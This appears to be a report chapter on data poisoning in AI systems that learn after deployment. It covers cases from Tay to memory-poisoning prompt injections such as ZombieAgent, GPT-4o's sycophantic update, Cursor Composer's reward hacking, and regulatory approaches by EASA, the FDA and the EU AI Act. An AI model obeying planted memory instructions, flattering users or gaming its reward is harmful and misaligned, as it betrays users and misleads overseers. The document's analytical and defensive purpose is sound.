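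Some ways of hardening a detector against disguised malware reduce its detection of ordinary malware much more than others. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, updated a Windows malware detector every month with 500 labelled programs and tested it on the following month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. One attack, MalGuise, disguises a program without breaking it by rewriting its internal jumps and adding instructions that do nothing. It got past the undefended detector 13% of the time. Training on disguised versions of the newest malware reduced this to 5.1% and lowered the detection of ordinary malware by at most 4 percentage points. Disguising the older training malware as well reduced MalGuise's success rate only slightly further, to 3.2%, but ordinary detection fell by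 32 to 44 points and each monthly update took about 18 hours instead of 45 minutes.

Neither version helped against a second attack, which slightly alters every part of the image that the detector computes from a program. That attack always succeeded unless the detector had trained against it specifically. It is less realistic, because the attacker changes the image directly and may be unable to build a working program that matches it. Still, the result suggests that a defender has to guess which attack will come next.

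In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacks never entered the detector's training data. *More Is Never Less* (2026) includes an experiment in which they can. From January 2022, a simulated attacker disguises every malware sample, and the disguised versions replace the originals in the pool from which the detector selects programs to train on. The detector can then learn to recognize the disguise, but the attacker also influences what it trains on. The simulated attacker uses the same method every month, whereas a real one could change it after each update.

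## Case reports from deployed systems

The attackers in these experiments were researchers who chose the target and measured the result. Outside the laboratory, most public information about an attack comes from the company that ran the system or from a firm that sells protection. Their reports can show that a type of attack happens in real products, but not how often, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. They also rarely show how a system that didn't keep learning would have performed over the same period.

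Some incidents that people call poisoning may have involved little learning. So in each case it matters who supplied the data, whether the system learned from it, how far the effect spread, how the operator noticed and reversed it, and who reported the incident.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the style of a young American. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft first deleted the worst of them, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas.

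Microsoft gave its own account of Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by corporate vice president Peter Lee. Lee wrote that the developers had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, and had expected it to improve by talking to more people. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe.

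One of Tay's weaknesses was that it repeated sentences on request, and some users had it repeat abuse. This did not involve learning, since a fixed model with the same function would have posted the same words. Removing the function would have stopped the repetition.

Other posts are harder to explain this way. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first "parroting" offensive remarks and later generating its own. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as poisoning. According to its entry, Tay's conversations influenced it directly, and the abuse eventually led it to produce similar language towards other users.

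But an offensive reply to an innocent question could also have come from Tay's original training data, or from text that it had stored and reused without any change to its parameters. Determining the cause would require Tay's logs, or a copy of the model from before the launch to test on the same questions, and Microsoft's post provides neither. Tay is good evidence that a crowd will attack a public chatbot within hours, but much weaker evidence about how quickly abusive messages can change a model's parameters.

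### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Spammers clearly targeted the learning process of Gmail's spam filter, which trains on users' reports that messages in their spam folders are not spam. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. Google recorded at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

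Elie Bursztein worked on Google's defences against abuse, so this is a first-hand account, but it describes the attempts without reporting whether any of them got more spam into people's inboxes, or for how long. It also doesn't compare the filter with one that ignored user reports. Such a filter would have been immune to this attack, but it would also have lost honest users' corrections.

Bursztein recommends three precautions for any classifier that learns from its users:

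- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of accounts or internet addresses, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its verdicts, and see how much has changed.
- Keep a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages, and release a new classifier only if it handles them correctly.

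The first precaution lowers the attacker's share of the data, which limits how far an attack can go, according to Kloft and Laskov's calculations. But attackers can buy more accounts. Bursztein blames the industry's widespread use of limits per account and per address for much of the growth of black markets in both.

Comparing the old and new classifiers reveals a change but not whether spammers caused it. The golden set can catch a general decline, but it would miss a change that affects only messages unlike those in it. Severi and colleagues' attack on malware detectors caused a similarly narrow change.

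Gmail also combines several systems, including a record of senders' reputations, a large linear classifier and a neural network. A spammer who skewed one of them would still have to get past the others.

### Mutant files on VirusTotal

MITRE also lists a 2020 poisoning incident on VirusTotal, the service whose verdicts many malware detectors learn from. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all of them had been compiled at the same time. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

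Some of the mutants did not work. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces the steps in MITRE's record, adds that several vendors began to classify the mutants as this ransomware even though most of the mutants would not run. According to this account, the mutants had poisoned the data that the vendors' models learn from.

The entry is weak evidence of harm because it names no vendor, cites no published investigation and gives no figures for detection before and after. The submitter and motive are unknown. Labeling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware is a mistake, but it does little damage unless it also makes detectors flag harmless programs or miss working malware. The case does confirm that a stranger can put a large batch of artificial files into a feed shared by several companies, and that at least some of those companies will accept the files as real malware.

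The sudden volume of files and their identical compile times exposed the submitter. Someone who sent fewer files over several months and varied the compile times would have been much harder to notice. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown in the laboratory that an attacker can get antivirus engines to label harmless files as malicious, and so poison detectors that train on those labels.

### Advertising in assistants' memory

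The best-documented recent case involves ordinary companies, not criminals. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests contained a second instruction, typically to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. An assistant that saved this as a note could favour the company weeks later, when the user asked about something else.

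Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by e-mail. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertised ways to "build presence in AI memory".

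The figures count attempts but don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a biased recommendation is invented. Microsoft sells the e-mail security product it suggests using to find the links, but it published the search terms, so other companies can look for the links too.

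Second-hand accounts of Microsoft's findings are less accurate. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

In this case, unlike in most, it is fairly clear what a system without learning would have done. An assistant with no memory would still have received the instruction, but it would not have carried a note into the next conversation. The user can delete the note, but only after realising that something is wrong. Microsoft says memory makes assistants much more useful but gives no measurement of the benefit.

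The button also gets around a safeguard. Microsoft tries to make its assistants separate the user's requests from the content of web pages and documents, so that they can treat that content as untrusted. A request in a link appears in the box where users type, so it may look like the user's own.

Security researchers have planted more dangerous notes in real products. MITRE describes a demonstration called ZombieAgent, in which the security company Radware sent an e-mail with hidden instructions to an inbox that a user had connected to ChatGPT. The user never had to open the e-mail. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the e-mail and stored memories containing instructions to save sensitive information from future conversations and to keep returning to an e-mail that the attacker controlled. In another demonstration, the security company HiddenLayer used a web page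 to plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw, the agent that Dash and colleagues tested.

MITRE labels both as exercises, not incidents. They show that an outsider could have done serious harm through these products' memory at the time. Microsoft's report shows that outsiders are trying to exploit such memory, though in the cases found so far they did it to win customers. Neither the exercises nor the report shows that a criminal has stolen from anyone this way.

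### A GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it show what researchers call *sycophancy*. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Ordinary feedback helped cause this, with no attacker involved. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

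OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the April update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

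An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the existing signals a weight of 1 − w, the frank answer's lead is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

With no weight on ratings, the frank answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. Once the weight on ratings, w, exceeds one third, the flattering answer scores higher, even though nobody has changed the existing signals or voted dishonestly.

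OpenAI's early assessment is that something like this happened, and that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company did not publish the weights or separate tests of each part. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

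The update had done well in automated tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it.

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the model had just learned to increase. A model that has learned to please its raters should do well when they rate it again, so adding participants would not have fixed this weakness.

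OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for roughly five days.

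This is a failure of robustness, because the people who supplied the ratings meant no harm. Hillel and colleagues also used ratings to plant false claims in a model. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it had kept the old version. It has since said that behaviour problems can block a release even when the measurements look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

### Products that retrain within hours

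OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), which Cursor published in September 2025, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks.

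| Model | Time between updates | Reported gain | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | None described |
| Composer 1.5 | As little as 5 hours | Edits staying in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.13%, delay down 10.3% | Automated tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Roughly 2 to 3 months | No figures published | Automated tests, expert trials, safety tests, small A/B test |

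The simplest version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible further suggestions.

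Cursor updates the model this often because its training method needs examples of what the current model does, not because programmers' habits change every two hours. After each change, the company has to release the new version and watch how people respond. The reported gain for Tab is relative to the previous model. If Cursor trained a model this way for a few weeks and then froze it, the model might keep most of that gain, at least until programming languages and tools changed.

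Composer's gains were measured in A/B tests, the closest these products offer to a comparison between updating a model and leaving it unchanged. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margin of error. The tests did not include an attack, so they did not measure security.

Cursor's real-time training of Composer went wrong at least twice without an attacker. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. In this case, Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

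Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of answers with edits would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more dangerous in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. That seems right for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less convincing for faults that users like or cannot see. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and a programmer may keep insecure code for years because it works.

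Frequent updates make such faults harder to contain. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its release to conclude that the update was bad. At one update every five hours, Composer could go through 14 versions in that time, each trained on people's responses to the previous one, so reverting one version would not remove the fault.

Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses users who try to manipulate the training. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so an attacker would struggle to supply a noticeable share, but an attack on a narrow target might need far fewer requests. Under the simplified reward, suppose honest programmers accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If 50 honest programmers see the suggestion, 5 accept it. Adding 10 fake users who always accept it raises the acceptance rate to 15 out of 60, exactly the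 25% threshold. These few examples would probably have little effect in a single large update, but an attacker could repeat them in every update.

To train the model that suggests edits in its Copilot assistant, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to score the suggestions against written criteria that GitHub's staff revise. Fake accounts therefore can't raise a suggestion's score by accepting it, but the training also lacks direct evidence of what programmers want, which Cursor collects every few hours.

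## What regulators allow after deployment

Cursor can release a new model every few hours because it doesn't need permission to change its code suggestions. A company that sells flight software or medical devices usually needs approval from an authority, which bases its decision on tests of a particular version. If the model keeps learning after approval, the tested version is no longer the one in use. Regulators have addressed this in three ways. The EU's aviation agency wants the model fixed at approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act permits learning in use with safeguards.

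These rules show what authorities accept, which may differ from what works. A regulator may exclude a sound method because nobody can yet prove it is sound, or accept a safeguard that nobody has tested against a capable attacker.

### Aircraft: a model fixed at approval

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper, which is not yet binding, describes what the agency is likely to ask of companies seeking approval. It covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, in which a model keeps learning during operation.

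Although the paper does not call online learning unsafe, an applicant would have no agreed way to show that a system using it meets the requirements, which in practice has much the same effect. EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, starts by defining the conditions in which the model will work, such as the weather or the brightness of a camera image. The applicant then gathers separate data for training, validation and testing, traces where the data came from, protects them from corruption, and shows that the finished model performs well enough under those conditions. A model that learned in flight would need the same checks for each new batch of data, and a new test after each update.

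EASA restricts even frozen models. Aviation software has an assurance level, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. For now, the agency will accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained without labels only at level D. It explains that operators have little experience with its guidance and that some methods needed to demonstrate safety at the highest levels do not exist yet.

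The agency turned this approach into draft rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Companies would train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes, with monitoring for declining performance or new risks. EASA says this keeps adaptation auditable and lets the technology develop within manageable limits. Public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and the agency still had to respond to them.

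In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, extending its guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning. Accepting reinforcement learning would not mean accepting a model that learns in flight, because a manufacturer can train the model in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

Under these proposals, the system records what happens, and engineers decide whether it needs a new version. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, cyber threats and misuse after deployment.

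The aviation industry's planned standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, takes the same position. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting the standard, describes a first issue limited to offline learning from labelled examples, at level C or below. The committee lists preventing online learning as one way to limit risk. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that changes between flights does not fit this scheme, because it could be correct on one flight and incorrect on the next.

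The first issue of the standard leaves out information security, which the committee has given to a separate group. It would therefore rule out poisoning through use but would not address attacks that a frozen model still faces, such as evasion. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, the same date as for a first report on security concerns.

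Freezing a model probably does less harm in aviation than in malware detection, where fixed detectors quickly lose accuracy. Runways change slowly, and the changes aren't meant to defeat landing aids. The agency's caution would be much harder to justify for a system whose opponents study it and change their methods every month.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device has to make a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the agency to approve specified future changes together with the device. They describe these in a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, divides them into three parts:

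- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

A hypothetical device detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it to catch more cases and to work with a third make. The protocol requires radiologists to label the new X-rays and the manufacturer to keep the test images separate from the training images. It allows a release only if the false-alarm rate has not risen and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs the device finds, is above 90%. The impact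 assessment includes the risk that a more sensitive model may raise more false alarms, which would take radiologists' attention away from other patients.

Suppose the retrained model finds 470 of the 500 collapsed lungs in the test images, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is approximately

0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 0.919

so the new version passes on sensitivity. If it had found 94 out of 100, its measured sensitivity would be the same, but the lower end would be 0.893 and it would fail. The larger test takes time. If the participating hospitals see ten confirmed cases a week, they need 50 weeks to supply 500.

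If the new version fails, the manufacturer keeps the old one. A change outside the plan, such as using the device to look for tumours, needs a new submission. The plan saves the manufacturer a separate FDA review of each expected change, but the manufacturer still has to take the time to collect evidence.

This kind of test mainly protects against accidental decline. It would miss a planted trigger like the one in Severi and colleagues' malware experiments.

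The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include updates that software makes automatically, so a device that learns continuously is possible in principle. But in a 2019 discussion paper, the agency wrote that the AI devices it had authorised so far typically had "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A plan like the one for the X-ray device moves the device from one locked version to the next, so an approved plan does not show that a device learns from each patient.

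### The AI Act: continuous learning with safeguards

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act permits high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to keep learning after deployment, and it attaches duties to that learning.

Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Suppose a lender's model estimates that 70% of people in some group repay their loans, when the true figure is 95%, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 90%. The lender then stops lending to the group and gets no new repayment records from it, so further learning can't correct the estimate.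 Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would supply the missing records, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

The duty in Article 15(4) to address feedback loops applies specifically to systems that learn in use. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may have to address them too, because a loop can change the data the model receives and so reduce the accuracy that Article 15(1) requires.

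Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to take technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A system that learns in use trains on the data it processes, so both paragraphs can apply to the same data. The lender's model could go wrong because it never sees certain repayments or because a fraudster has faked some.

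Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That phrase describes an intruder well, but it is less clear that it describes a customer who gives dishonest ratings through a button the provider supplied. Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker needed only to give such ratings.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty is slightly stricter for robustness than for security, perhaps because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. On its own, this difference would favour fast adaptation over protection from poisoning, but they also read the Act as requiring providers to balance all its requirements and keep the remaining risk acceptable. A provider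 could therefore hardly defend an easily poisoned system on the grounds that it adapts well.

Article 15(4) calls for technical and organisational measures for robustness, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions for security. Some of the most useful defences against poisoning are organisational, such as having a person review updates or deciding who may contribute data. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act implicitly requires providers to take such measures for security as well.

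### When a learning system needs a new assessment

A provider has to assess whether a high-risk system conforms to the EU AI Act before selling it, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Continuous learning would be impossible in practice if every update counted as a substantial modification, so Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

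The Act is therefore closer to the FDA's approach than the phrase "continuous learning" suggests. A provider cannot list the parameter values that a model will learn from data it has not yet seen, but it can describe what the model will learn from, how far its performance may move and what will happen if it moves further. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas under the Act the provider does its own assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring.

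An attacker could exploit the exemption. If poisoning changes how the system handles only a few inputs, overall performance may stay within the range the provider described, and nothing would prompt a new assessment.

The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15, but the exemption in Article 43(4) is in a later part. The Act therefore lets a lender's model learn in use, while EASA's proposed rules would not let a landing aid do so.

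### What "consistent" performance means

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". The lifecycle might begin with design or only with use. Machine-learning researchers often use variance to measure how much performance changes over time, and a low variance could count as consistent, though how low would depend on the context.

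Variance in accuracy does not distinguish a model that is improving from one that is getting worse. Suppose a learning model's accuracy over four quarters is 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, while a fixed model's accuracy falls from 96% to 94%, 92% and 90%. Both have a mean of 93% and a variance of 5 squared percentage points. A model that stayed at 80% all year would have a variance of zero and score better than either. A minimum level of performance, together with a limit on how far performance may fall, would fit the purpose of the rule better.

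A fixed model does not automatically satisfy the requirement either. Nolte and colleagues note that providers must regularly reassess what level of robustness is appropriate in light of the state of the art. A fixed model could therefore fall short because its environment has changed or better methods have become available.

Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, and a provider that follows an officially accepted standard may presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. Under the Act's first timetable, the high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards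 were not ready.

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to resist attacks poorly, while one optimised to resist them may be less accurate and less fair. An organisation generally cannot maximise all these properties at once, so it has to decide which matter most for a particular use. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not specify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in security. If the system keeps learning after deployment, the organisation also has to weigh how quickly it adapts.

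### Testing, staged release and rollback

Whatever the law permits, careful operators take several steps before relying on an update. EASA's concept paper recommends checking for drift on recorded data and keeping strict version control, so that only tested and approved models go into use. Companies outside aviation commonly also try the update alongside the old version and release it gradually. Each step finds different faults and takes a different amount of time.

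| Step | Faults it can reveal | What determines the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data kept out of training | A general decline, or failure on known attacks | Often hours with existing labels, but weeks or months if experts must label new data |
| Run beside the old version without acting on its answers | Unexpected changes in behaviour | How much traffic the operator needs to see |
| Release to a small share of users | Harm that appears only in real use | The size of the share and how soon failures come to light |
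| Release to everyone and keep the old version | Faults that the other steps missed | No delay before release, but time to notice a fault and switch back |

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and an update raises its failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs the outcomes of roughly 1,200 requests to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. With 1% of users on the new version, those requests take 12 days to arrive. If failures are discovered a week after they happen, the operator detects the increase after 19 days, when the update has caused about 19 extra failures. After a full release, the 1,200 requests would arrive within three hours, but the update would cause about 710 extra failures during the week it takes for their outcomes to appear.

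The slow release is clearly better if the old version still works well. That is less clear if the update is meant to stop a new kind of attack, because 99% of users remain exposed for those 19 days. An operator can shorten the wait by enlarging the first group, but a bad update would then cause more failures.

Keeping the old version limits the damage only after someone has noticed the problem, as with OpenAI's flattering update. If a system learns continuously, the operator also has to decide how far back to go, since a gradual attack may have begun many versions earlier. Restoring an old model does not help for long if it then learns from the same poisoned data.

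Long intervals between updates offer less protection than they seem to. They hinder an attacker who has to move a detector's mean a long way, as Nelson's formula showed, but the most distant exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed only 0.18 radii. Against a detector that keeps all its data and starts with 1,000 points, an attacker could achieve that in a single round with m poisoned points, where

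m / (1,000 + m) = 0.18

or about 220 points. A quarterly schedule would leave the detector out of date for up to three months and still let this attack through at the next update. Testing the retrained detector on that exploit before release would stop it, provided the operator already had a copy.
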